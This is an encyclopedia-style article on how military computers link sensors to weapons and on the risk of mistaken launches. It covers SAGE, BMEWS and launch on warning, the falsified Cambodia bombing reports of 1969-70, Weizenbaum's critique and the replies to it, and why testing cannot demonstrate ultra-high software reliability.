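# Military computers and the risk of mistaken launches

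## How military computers came to stand between a sensor and a weapon

Armed forces use computers to collect and interpret reports from radars and satellites, show the results to commanders, send orders to weapons, and guide those weapons. The practice dates from the late 1950s, when the United States connected large digital computers to its air-defence radars. A faulty program, or a sound program working on false data, can contribute to a *mistaken launch*, in which a person or machine launches or fires a weapon because of an error.

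The military computers used with nuclear weapons belong to two overlapping systems. An *early-warning system* consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. *Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. A *false alarm* is a report of an attack that is not taking place. No false alarm has so far led to a nuclear launch, and a good deal more would have to go wrong for one to do so.

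### The chain from sensor to weapon

Six links connect the first sign of an attack to the weapon that answers it.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Heat from a rocket motor, or a radio echo from an aircraft or missile | Detections, with a time and a direction, and from radar a distance |
| Data processing | Detections from one sensor or many | A track: where the object is, how fast it is moving, where it is going |
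| Display and assessment | Tracks, intelligence, telephone calls to the sensor sites | A judgement on whether an attack is under way, and how large it is |
| Decision | That judgement, and a set of prepared responses | A choice to fire, to wait or to do nothing |
| Release order | The choice, with codes that prove who made it | A message that weapon crews can authenticate |
| Weapon | The order, and target data loaded beforehand | A launch, a flight path and a point of impact |

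*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the chain from sensor to weapon for a US response to a Russian missile attack. The chain includes the northern warning radars, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the President, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The launch order travels as an "emergency action message" to the crews of land-based missiles and submarines. A warship defending itself against an aircraft uses much the same chain, with a captain in place of the President.

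People work mostly in the middle of the chain, at assessment and decision. They rarely handle raw sensor data. Instead, they see a program's interpretation of it, and people further along the chain get shorter summaries.

Two terms describe how much control a person has over the system. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Neither term covers how many seconds the person has to decide, or whether they have any evidence apart from the screen.

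### How computers entered the chain

The United States brought computers into air defence because of the threat from bombers. In September 1949 an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris east of Kamchatka, and the United States learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an air-defence radar station. He found equipment brought back from the Second World War and operators with minimal instruction, according to a history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of his campaign for better air defence. Bombers could also fly in low, beneath the beams of radars that stood too far apart. The committee that Valley chaired wanted many radars close together, so something had to combine all their reports while the aircraft were still in the air.

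Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he asked for a machine that was fast enough. MIT was already building one, called Whirlwind. In September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field sent a signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, and a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's monitor. The argument over automation continued, and the opening chapter of Air Defense Command's official history, *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, covers the years to 1953 under the title "The Automation Debate". The resulting system was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The Air Force declared the first SAGE computer, in New Jersey, operational on 1 July 1958. The whole network, with 24 direction centres, was working by 1963 and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran until 1983.

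In *Sage*, the engineers Everett, Zraket and Bennington described what a SAGE direction centre took in and sent out. Radar data arrived automatically by telephone line. Flight plans and weather reports came by teletype or voice, and clerks punched some of them onto cards. A program of 75,000 instructions converted everything to one map, followed each aircraft, drew the displays, and sent guidance to interceptors and missiles. More than a hundred officers and airmen sat at consoles. They made the judgements that the engineers thought a machine would make badly, above all whether an aircraft was hostile and whether to commit a weapon against it. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* shows one of their tools, a light gun used to assign an identification number to an aircraft on the screen.

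SAGE left the decision to commit weapons to a human operator but automated the work before and after it. The program filtered the information the operator received. It could also force a high-priority display onto the console, and a second, smaller screen could explain why the computer had rejected an operator's action. This was a sensible way to manage crowded airspace in 1958, but a mistake in the program could shape the operator's judgement even though the operator still made the decision.

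SAGE was built to defend against bombers but came too late, because by 1963 the main threat had shifted to missiles. Its design still spread. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history of these projects, Volmar (2019) counts nearly two dozen command systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them based in some way on SAGE.

A computer could predict a missile's path more easily than a bomber's, because a bomber can turn. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) coasts after its engines burn out, along a path largely fixed by gravity, so a few accurate positions early in the flight are enough to work out roughly where the warhead will land. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) relied on this. According to Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force proposed three northern radar sites in June 1955 but shelved them because of the price, about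 $1.3 billion. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and within weeks the Air Force had a new written requirement for radars that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, with 100 per cent reliability as the goal.

Each main site used a scanning radar with an antenna 400 feet wide and 165 feet high, which sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7. A rising missile crossed the lower fan and then the upper. A computer estimated the missile's trajectory from its position, course and speed, and the planners expected it to predict the impact point to within a 300-mile radius. A separate tracking radar could then follow the object to refine the predicted impact area and reduce the rate of false alarms. The results went to Colorado Springs over two independent communication routes, in case one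 broke down.

The budget upset this division of labour. The site at Thule, Greenland, reached its initial operating capability on 1 October 1960 with four scanning radars but without the tracker, which the designers had included partly to weed out false alarms. Builders finished the tracker the following July, and tests lasted until December 1961. The Federation of American Scientists dates the other two sites to 1961 (Clear, Alaska) and 1963 (Fylingdales, England).

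The weapons also acquired computers. The Minuteman, a land-based American missile that went on alert in 1962, carried a small digital computer that read its gyroscopes and accelerometers and steered it towards a target. The crew loaded the target data in advance. Nobody could recall the missile after launch.

To link warnings to weapons, the Department of Defense set up the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex") in 1962. The system was meant to bring warnings to the President and the Secretary of Defense and to carry their orders to forces anywhere. In *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, Pearson (2000) lists four kinds of element: sensors, command posts, computers and communications networks. Pearson ties the project to a change of strategy. In the 1950s American doctrine called for one overwhelming nuclear reply, and each armed service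 could manage that with its own link to the country's leaders. Later doctrine called for a choice among responses, so the President needed a common picture of the situation and a way to reach every force.

The services wanted to keep their own equipment, and largely did. In the 1960s WWMCCS had nearly 160 computer systems at 81 locations, running 30 different general-purpose software systems. Pearson reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, could find nobody with a thorough general understanding of the WWMCCS data-processing program. Orders to hold fire or stand clear depend on the same equipment as orders to shoot, and some messages went astray. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the USS *Liberty*, a naval intelligence ship, five high-priority messages to move away from the coast. None arrived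 for more than 13 hours, and by then Israeli aircraft and boats had attacked the ship and killed 34 of its crew.

### The minutes available

Speed was the main argument for this machinery. The BMEWS planners expected a Soviet ICBM to fly for 33 to 46 minutes and hoped for at least 15 minutes' warning before impact. Intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 such missiles by 1960. People could not have plotted a hundred trajectories by hand in that time and still left a commander time to think.

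More recent estimates allow less time. Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, puts the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States at less than 30 minutes. He subtracts the time American crews need to launch, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including detection, assessment, calls up the chain of command and, quite possibly, waking the President. Bruce Blair, who compiled the launch timeline and had once been a missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that a President would have at most 10 minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* on nuclear command, reports analysts' estimates of less than 10. These estimates assume a hypothetical attack, since nobody has timed a real one, but they roughly agree.

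A submarine can fire from much closer. Its missile might arrive in only about 10 to 15 minutes, depending on where the submarine is, and in the worst case there is almost no time to decide.

*Launch on warning* means launching missiles on sensor reports of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Missiles in silos may not survive an attack, and warning offers a chance to use them first. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and White House science adviser, recognized this by mid-1959. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, he wrote that detecting a Soviet launch would give time to ready American missiles so that they could be "fired before they are destroyed". The National Security Archive (2019) has traced the policy's critics, some of them inside the government. Under this policy, a computer error could lead to a mistaken launch, because the country no longer waits for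 an actual explosion to confirm what its sensors report.

Congress was uneasy about how little time a president would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 it asked for a study of ways to lengthen that time. The resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, records the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning.

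The usual safeguard is *dual phenomenology*, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles must agree before commanders conclude that an attack is under way. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes how their data passes through ground sites to decision-makers. Radars detect radio waves bouncing off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud might set off a satellite's infrared sensor, but it should not produce an echo on a radar in Greenland.

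Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack uses up time that the President would otherwise have, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite could have picked up the launch. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary of a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, leaders are supposed to receive warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. It is hard to see how warning could be both timely and unambiguous in the first minutes of an attack. The requirement also protects only against faults in the sensors. If the error arises later, in a computer that merges both data streams or in the display, the screen may show two sensors in agreement when neither has detected anything, and somebody then has to telephone the sensor sites to check.

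### Where a computer error does its harm

A computer can contribute to a mistaken launch by misinforming the person who decides whether to launch. The sensor may have picked up something harmless, the program may have classified it wrongly, or the display may show data that didn't come from a sensor. The officer or President who acts on this information may follow every procedure correctly. Having a person make the decision helps only if that person has another source of evidence and the time to consult it.

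A computer can also release or aim a weapon wrongly by itself, even when the picture on the screen is accurate. A guidance program may steer a missile to the wrong place after a proper order, or a defensive system in automatic mode may engage a friendly aircraft before its operator can step in. Requiring approval for each shot can help prevent wrongful releases, but it cannot stop a weapon from missing its approved target because of an arithmetic error.

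False records in military computers can take weeks or months to do damage. The computers store target lists, unit positions and accounts of past operations, which commanders later use to make plans. A wrong entry does not set off an alarm. It may come from a fault in the machine, but a person can also enter a false report on purpose. If the report is in the right format, the software will store it, add it to the totals and print it for a superior who has no reason to doubt it.

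## Admiral Moorer's remark and the falsified Cambodia bombing reports

For fourteen months in 1969 and 1970, US officers filed false reports that B-52s were striking South Vietnam when they were attacking bases in Cambodia. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the scheme came to light in 1973, reportedly said of the bombing records that it was unfortunate to become slaves to computers. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for a warning about automatic missile launches.

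### Moorer's remark and his posts

The attribution appears to go back to chapter 9 of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The remark's exact wording, date and setting are unverified, so the evidence supports only a paraphrase. The transcripts of the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearings in July and August 1973 are the obvious place to look for the original.

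The Joint Chiefs are the heads of the armed services, who meet under a Chairman. Moorer joined them in 1967 as head of the Navy and became Chairman in 1970. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer, 1986* (1986), he corrected an interviewer who dated his chairmanship from 1969. General Earle Wheeler was Chairman during the secret raids. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of Admiral Thomas H. Moorer* (1972) concerns Moorer's second two-year term, during which the 1973 hearings took place.

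The Joint Chiefs were among the few people in the Pentagon who knew about the raids, and Moorer was a member throughout. If he did complain in 1973 of slavery to computers, he had probably not been fooled by a printout himself.

### How the reports were falsified

Cambodia was officially neutral, but North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces had at least 15 bases along its border with South Vietnam. On 15 March 1969, President Nixon authorized the bombing of these bases and insisted on secrecy. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to hide the raids from Congress and the press, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). Forty-eight B-52s flew the first strike on 18 March. The campaign was called Operation Menu because its six target areas had code names such as Breakfast, Lunch and Dessert.

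The planners hid the Menu raids on Cambodia among the regular B-52 flights from Guam to bomb South Vietnam. Crews on a Menu mission took off with an official target in South Vietnam. The commander of the air division on Guam personally told the pilots and navigators where they were really going, but not the rest of the crew. Kissinger had suggested not telling the pilots and navigators either, but officers explained that their instruments would show them when they were over Cambodia.

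The switch took place at a radar station at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam. The station was part of Combat Skyspot, a system that guided bombers from the ground to their bomb-release points. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought the real targets in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews. The crews did the calculations, prepared input tapes for the computer and sent the coordinates to the bombers that night. On its final run, each aircraft passed over or near its official target, then dropped its bombs across the border in Cambodia. Afterwards, Knight collected and burned every paper that showed the real location. The strike report gave the coordinates of the official target in South Vietnam.

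The computer at Bien Hoa had the correct coordinates; otherwise the bombs would have landed somewhere else. A person added the false coordinates to the records after the raid by filling in a form.

The Air Force used its records of missions and flying hours to work out how much fuel and ammunition it needed and how many spare parts to order. B-52s that flew to Cambodia used fuel and bombs like any others, so filing no report would have left a gap that led somebody in the supply system to ask why. Kissinger later called the solution "double bookkeeping". The supply staff received a complete set of entries with false locations, and selected officials learned the truth through private messages outside the normal channels.

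This may explain what Moorer meant, if he said it. An official who wanted to keep a raid secret still had to make an entry for it in the accounting system, and he might well resent that. This reading is a guess, but it fits the facts better than a story in which a computer made a mistake and people acted on it.

The false entries misled senior officials. Neither the Secretary of the Air Force nor the Air Force Vice Chief of Staff knew about Menu. In an August 1973 report to Congress, the Pentagon maintained that everyone in the reporting chain had received the information he needed, and that the others "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties". The Pentagon offered this as a defence, but it also explains why nobody questioned the entries, which matched even the fuel bill.

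The Air Force sometimes carried out real strikes to support the cover story. In August 1973 TIME's *The World* described a top-secret memorandum that Wheeler had written on 20 November 1969. He recommended that 41 B-52s strike inside Cambodia while others bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos. The cover strikes would make the night's operations look normal and provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries".

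The number of raids is uncertain. TIME gave a figure of 3,630 unreported missions, based on testimony to the committee, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 3,875.

The falsified records still misled Congress long after the raids ended. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Department of Defense for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The reply mentioned no B-52 attacks before May 1970. The staff who compiled it may have copied the files in good faith, or someone who knew the files were false may have kept quiet. Only in the first case would this be an example of people trusting a record because of its source.

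### Who answered for the false reports

Knight exposed the scheme in a December 1972 letter to Senator William Proxmire. His misgivings had led to two bad performance ratings, and he had resigned after the Air Force passed him over for promotion. Proxmire forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes, a member of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes waited until July 1973, when General George Brown, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam in 1969, came before the committee for confirmation as Air Force Chief of Staff. Hughes asked him whether there had been air strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session and confirmed the strikes there. Four days later Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger acknowledged the bombing.

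It was then hard to establish that anyone had ordered false reports. The Pentagon said that higher authority had approved the procedures Knight described, including the burning. Melvin Laird, Secretary of Defense at the time of the raids, said he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification, and had not known about the burning. Kissinger told *The New York Times* that the White House had neither ordered nor known of any falsification, which he thought deplorable. Wheeler said that Nixon had personally demanded the tightest security and that the military had worked out the mechanics. He denied any intent to deceive, saying that the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. A charge of falsification under military law would have required such intent.

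Laird's position weakened when the committee released Wheeler's memorandum of November 1969, which carried Laird's initials, but he still insisted he had authorized only a special reporting procedure. The practice had also spread beyond the B-52s. George Moses, a former Air Force captain, testified that he was told to falsify reports of fighter-bomber strikes in Cambodia soon after American ground troops entered the country in spring 1970.

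In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee decided against including the false records in its proposed articles of impeachment against Nixon.

These officials divided the falsification into parts (a demand for secrecy, a reporting procedure, the burning of some paper), and each man admitted to a part that sounded harmless. An organization can do this without a computer. None of the officials blamed a program. Moorer's reported remark comes closest to blaming the computer, which deserved very little blame on the facts of the case.

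The falsified Menu reports are weak evidence about mistaken launches, because the bombs fell where the President wanted and no program failed. A clerk with a paper ledger would also have passed on the false coordinates. The case is better evidence of how easily people accept a well-formed record and how hard it can be to find who is responsible for one. It doesn't show whether a printout deceives people more readily than a typed page, which would have to be tested in experiments on trust in machines.

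The episode has a counterpart in missile warning, where dual phenomenology gives commanders a second source against which to check a warning. Knight destroyed the second source for the raids when he burned the real coordinates. A suspicious auditor could then compare a strike report only with other documents that contained the same false account. Knight, who remembered what he had burned, corrected the record more than four years after the first raid.

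### Weizenbaum and the programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum published the main argument of his case against military computers in the journal *Science* a year before the Senate learned of the Cambodia raids. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) divided large programs into those that rest on a theory and those that do not. His example of a program that rests on a theory was Mathlab, which does applied mathematics. If a user thinks Mathlab has produced a wrong answer, and the program has no errors, the user must be disagreeing with some piece of mathematics and can look it up.

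Users of many government and military programs had nothing like this to look up. Weizenbaum called these programs patchworks of programming techniques, strung together until they worked, and gave as examples the target-selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years. By the time one came into use, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team could still explain its inner workings.

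Weizenbaum concluded from this that people end up making decisions by rules that nobody can state. He also concluded that they cannot change those rules, because any large change to a program they don't understand in detail is likely to stop it working altogether. He pointed to the operating systems of some large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could replace because too many people depended on them. An awkward operating system is only a nuisance, but he thought the same problem was far more serious in systems that helped officials make policy.

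Weizenbaum argued that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while believing that they were still in charge, and that as a result "responsibility has altogether evaporated". He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author, and agree or disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense, so their users had nobody to disagree with.

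The argument is plausible, but Weizenbaum gave little evidence for it. He named two types of military system but described no occasion on which an officer failed to understand one and acted wrongly as a result. Edmund Berkeley, the editor of Computers and People (1976), reprinted part of the book. He admired it but warned that some of its sweeping statements were open to serious questioning, starting with "How do you know?"

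Cambodia fits only part of the theory. The people who ran the reporting system understood how it worked. Knight could describe it step by step, and so could the officers who designed it. Responsibility became hard to locate because people arranged things that way. Weizenbaum's point about authors does apply to the people who received the reports. They saw a strike report as a row of coordinates, with no sign that anyone had chosen to write something untrue.

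On 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons whose instruments a satellite was monitoring. Weizenbaum wrote that a similar error in a military command system "could launch a fleet of nuclear tipped missiles". He added that only censorship kept the public from knowing how many such events had already happened with non-nuclear weapons.

The loss of the balloons shows that a software error can destroy equipment on a large scale. It is weak evidence about missiles, because Weizenbaum did not explain what safeguards the balloon system had, and nuclear weapons had many, including crews who had to authenticate an order. The remark about censorship cannot be tested, since the lack of known cases would itself be taken as evidence of censorship. Elsewhere in the article he wrote, more carefully, that most of the harm computers might do depended on the properties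 people attributed to them, which better describes what happened with the Cambodia reports.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Weizenbaum credited part of his argument to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Weizenbaum quotes a warning that Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener accepted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that this may take longer than the machine takes to finish its task. People are free to criticize what the machine does, he wrote, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

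Wiener's complaint is different from Weizenbaum's, and it is a stronger one for missile warning. The patchwork programs Weizenbaum describes become incomprehensible because they are badly documented and their makers have left, so better records and a stable staff would help. Wiener's problem remains even when the program is well written and its programmers are available. If they need a week to find out why it reported an attack, their explanation comes too late for a President who has perhaps ten minutes.

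The Cambodia case differs from a launch decision because the false reports could be corrected years later, while after a nuclear launch there might be nothing left to correct. The Senate committee learned the truth more than four years after the first raid, and it could still question the officials responsible and get the real figures from the Pentagon. That was too late for the people who were bombed, but the correction was still worth having.

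Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a reply to Wiener in *Science* later in 1960. Samuel had written a program that improved at draughts by playing, so he knew that machines could surprise their makers. He denied that such a machine had a will of its own. He argued that, except when it malfunctioned, its output followed from what people had put in, and that any intentions it seemed to have were those of the people who had programmed and instructed it.

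The Cambodia reports fit Samuel's view almost perfectly, since senators received false coordinates that officers had entered into the computer. His view settles who is responsible, but it does not answer Wiener's concern about time, which applies even if machines have no will of their own. A computer that follows its programmers' instructions exactly may still finish before anyone notices that the instructions were wrong and steps in.

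### The replies to Weizenbaum's book

*Computer Power and Human Reason* annoyed several artificial intelligence researchers, none more than John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field. In a draft review from March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's position was hard to determine because he would make an extreme statement and later contradict it. The two men then argued by computer message.

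McCarthy (1976) wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that when the Defense Department or anyone else puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticize the assumptions. These might be merely wrong data or, worse, might be built into the program itself. He thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame a narrow kind of rationality for much of what governments did with computers.

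The distinction in that reply explains the Cambodia case quite well, though the reply mentions neither Moorer nor mistaken launches. The data were wrong and the people who entered them knew it, so the case can be explained without a fault of reason or a computer that no one understood. McCarthy's advice is less helpful to the person reading the output. A senator reading a strike report, or a general looking at a warning display, has to work out that an assumption is wrong before he can criticize it, and the output looks the same whether the assumption is right or wrong.

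Weizenbaum and McCarthy might have pursued this, since they disagreed sharply about the military. Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) puts "Defense" in quotation marks and calls the department bad on the whole. It also defends his account of speech recognition research, in which he had written that the chief sponsor regarded the work as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". McCarthy believed the country had suffered because scientists had become estranged from defence work.

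McCarthy and Weizenbaum let the subject drop. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate and proposed to leave out, if possible, the question of whether the Defense Department was good or bad. His list of topics covered computer psychotherapy, the morality of some kinds of research and whether a computer could understand human beings. It did not include programs that nobody could explain, and neither did Weizenbaum's list of the five main points that McCarthy's draft review had found in the book. Weizenbaum accepted one of the five without reservation, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do, and remarked at the end that it was no wonder the two men talked past one another.

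Bruce Buchanan, one of McCarthy's colleagues at Stanford, gave a calmer answer. He had helped write Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum had praised in 1972 alongside Mathlab because a user could trace its knowledge to explicit theories. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) took the main point of chapter 9 to be that programs are not easily understood. He conceded that this was a great shortcoming, though one that had not escaped notice, and agreed that managers of many sorts had given up some of their responsibility to technology.

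Buchanan disagreed that computers should be kept away from such decisions. He thought a program was most dangerous in the hands of a poor manager, whereas a competent one understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Programmers could help by writing software that shows its line of reasoning from problem to solution and answers questions about its assumptions. He preferred the attitude of Wiener's later book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which recommended giving people and computers the work that suits each.

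Buchanan's reply is the most useful to someone designing a warning system, because he specifies what the program and its user would each have to do. It would have helped less with the Cambodia reports. A program that explained its totals would have traced them to the individual strike reports, which all looked genuine. Someone could catch the error only by comparing the reports with evidence from outside the system, such as a navigator's recollection of where he had flown.

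## Why large military programs contain errors that tests miss

Officers falsified the Cambodia reports. A program can also mislead people when everyone who worked on it was honest and competent, even after years of testing. The fault may be in the written requirements or the code, or it may arise from a circumstance that nobody considered when writing either.

A *specification error* is a mistake or gap in a program's requirements. Suppose an air force orders a program that sounds an alarm once a radar has detected five missiles, but the officers who write the requirements forget to add "within ten minutes". The programmers build exactly what the requirements describe. Over the next year, a neighbouring country test-fires five missiles, weeks apart, and the fifth sets off the alarm.

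A *coding error* is a place where the code departs from the requirements. The officers add the time limit, but a programmer types the symbol for "more than five" where the document has "five or more", so the alarm doesn't go off for exactly five missiles.

Even after the programmers fix both mistakes, the program can still fail in a condition nobody foresaw. Suppose that, after the officers have written the requirements, a company designs and launches a rocket that drops four boosters at high altitude, so the radar picks up five objects climbing together. One could call this a specification error too, since a better document would have covered it, and the boundary is blurred in practice. But the distinction matters for prevention, because a careful reviewer could have noticed the missing time limit but could not have known about a rocket that hadn't been designed yet.

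Testers usually work out the right answer from the written requirements and compare it with the program's output. This method is good for finding the wrong symbol but nearly useless for finding the missing time limit, because the tester's expected answer comes from the same faulty document. The tests also leave out the new rocket. Hardware can fail too, as a chip in the American warning system did in 1980, and then it matters whether the programmers planned for faulty data from the machine itself.

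### Why a program is unlike a bridge

A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry and a 42-tonne lorry will also hold a 41-tonne one. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) attributed this kind of confidence to the continuous functions that describe most traditional engineering products. With a continuous function, a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. An engineer who keeps every part within its normal working range can therefore test some points and calculate what happens between them.

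A program that works correctly for one value can fail at the next. Suppose a tracking program stores the number of objects in view in eight binary digits, which can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. It displays 200 objects correctly, and then 255, but when one more appears, the counter returns to zero and the screen shows no objects. A tester who knows about the eight-digit limit will try 256, but a large program has thousands of such boundary cases, and many depend on a combination of values or the order in which messages arrive. Some depend on how long the machine has been running, as with the clock error in the Patriot air-defence system.

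Computer chips also work in discrete steps, yet they are far more reliable than programs. Parnas attributed this to repetition. A chip consists largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each small circuit in every state it can take. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write software that way. Dividing a program into small modules and checking each one helps, but the modules interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind. Testers cannot try every input either, because a program that reads only ten numbers, each of 32 binary digits, has about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs.

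### How much testing would be enough

Testers can still take a sample, as a pollster does, and work out how much it proves. Assume that failures come at random at a constant average rate. If the true rate is *r* per hour, the probability of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. A worse program has an even smaller chance of getting through. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, the testers need a run so long that a program with a rate of *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

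e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20) / *r*, or about 3 / *r*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The copies help only if each receives different inputs, because identical programs given identical inputs will fail together. If even one copy fails, the programmers change the program to fix the error, and strictly speaking the testers should then start again from zero.

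The target in the first row is modest, because a warning centre runs continuously and one failure every 100,000 hours means about one every eleven years. The second row is closer to what regulators require of the most critical equipment in civil aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation for a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

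Even if testers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate, testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, which is not certain, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

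Programs that rarely receive input need less testing time, because the amount of testing depends on the number of inputs. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. This makes little difference for a missile-warning computer, which receives radar data constantly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered evidence from testing, growth curves, redundant designs and good engineering practice. They found that for some real applications all of it together fell short of the required confidence, often by several orders of magnitude. A government could field a system that falls short in this way with limited confidence, decline to field it, or openly set a lower requirement. They regarded lowering the requirement as a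 political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but thought that after a billion simulated hours, the weak point may be the simulator or the program that marks the answers right or wrong. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, and a few lines of code that shut down a reactor are much easier to show to be reliable than an air traffic control network.

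All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. Airlines have records of millions of flights, but there is no record of a large nuclear attack, so testers have to invent one. They will tend to invent the attack that the designers had in mind, and an enemy has good reason to choose a different one. Parnas pointed out that programmers cannot write software to aim weapons without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy may change those weapons on the day of battle. He added that engineers test even minor changes to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to combat, and that faults still turn up in battle.

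In a conventional war, programmers can repair some of these faults during the fighting. Parnas recalled that the services flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear exchange would end too quickly for such repairs.

### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, a research programme for sensors and weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Pentagon office running SDI convened a panel on computing, which Parnas joined. On 28 June 1985 he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why the software would be untrustworthy. According to The New York Times (1985), he had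 reached this view after the panel's first meeting. He did not oppose weapons work, and had helped develop the software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft.

The SDI software would have had to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and judge whether each shot had worked. It would have run on a network of computers, some of which the enemy might already have destroyed, and nobody could predict which ones. The number of targets was also unknown, so programmers could not work out the heaviest load in advance and make sure that every calculation finished on time. The battle would have been too short for people to intervene much, so if the software misidentified a harmless rocket as an attack, they might have been unable to stop it from firing.

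Parnas's main argument was about how software becomes reliable. He called programming "a trial and error craft", in which programmers do not expect their work to be right the first time. Companies release a program when testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers, and users then find more. This works tolerably well for a payroll system, but SDI would have had to work the first time it was used in a real attack.

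David Parnas considered the possible remedies and thought none of them sufficient for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a real-time program using the best academic methods. He and the laboratories expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. The methods did reduce errors, but engineers could apply them well only if they had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. He had even less hope for artificial intelligence. He admired some programs that solved problems once thought to need human intelligence, but found that they relied on ordinary scientific methods and offered no special technique that would help SDI. He was more critical of rule-based programs, which imitated the rules of thumb of human experts. Their makers added a rule whenever they found a case the existing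 rules did not handle, and he trusted the results even less than ordinary badly structured code.

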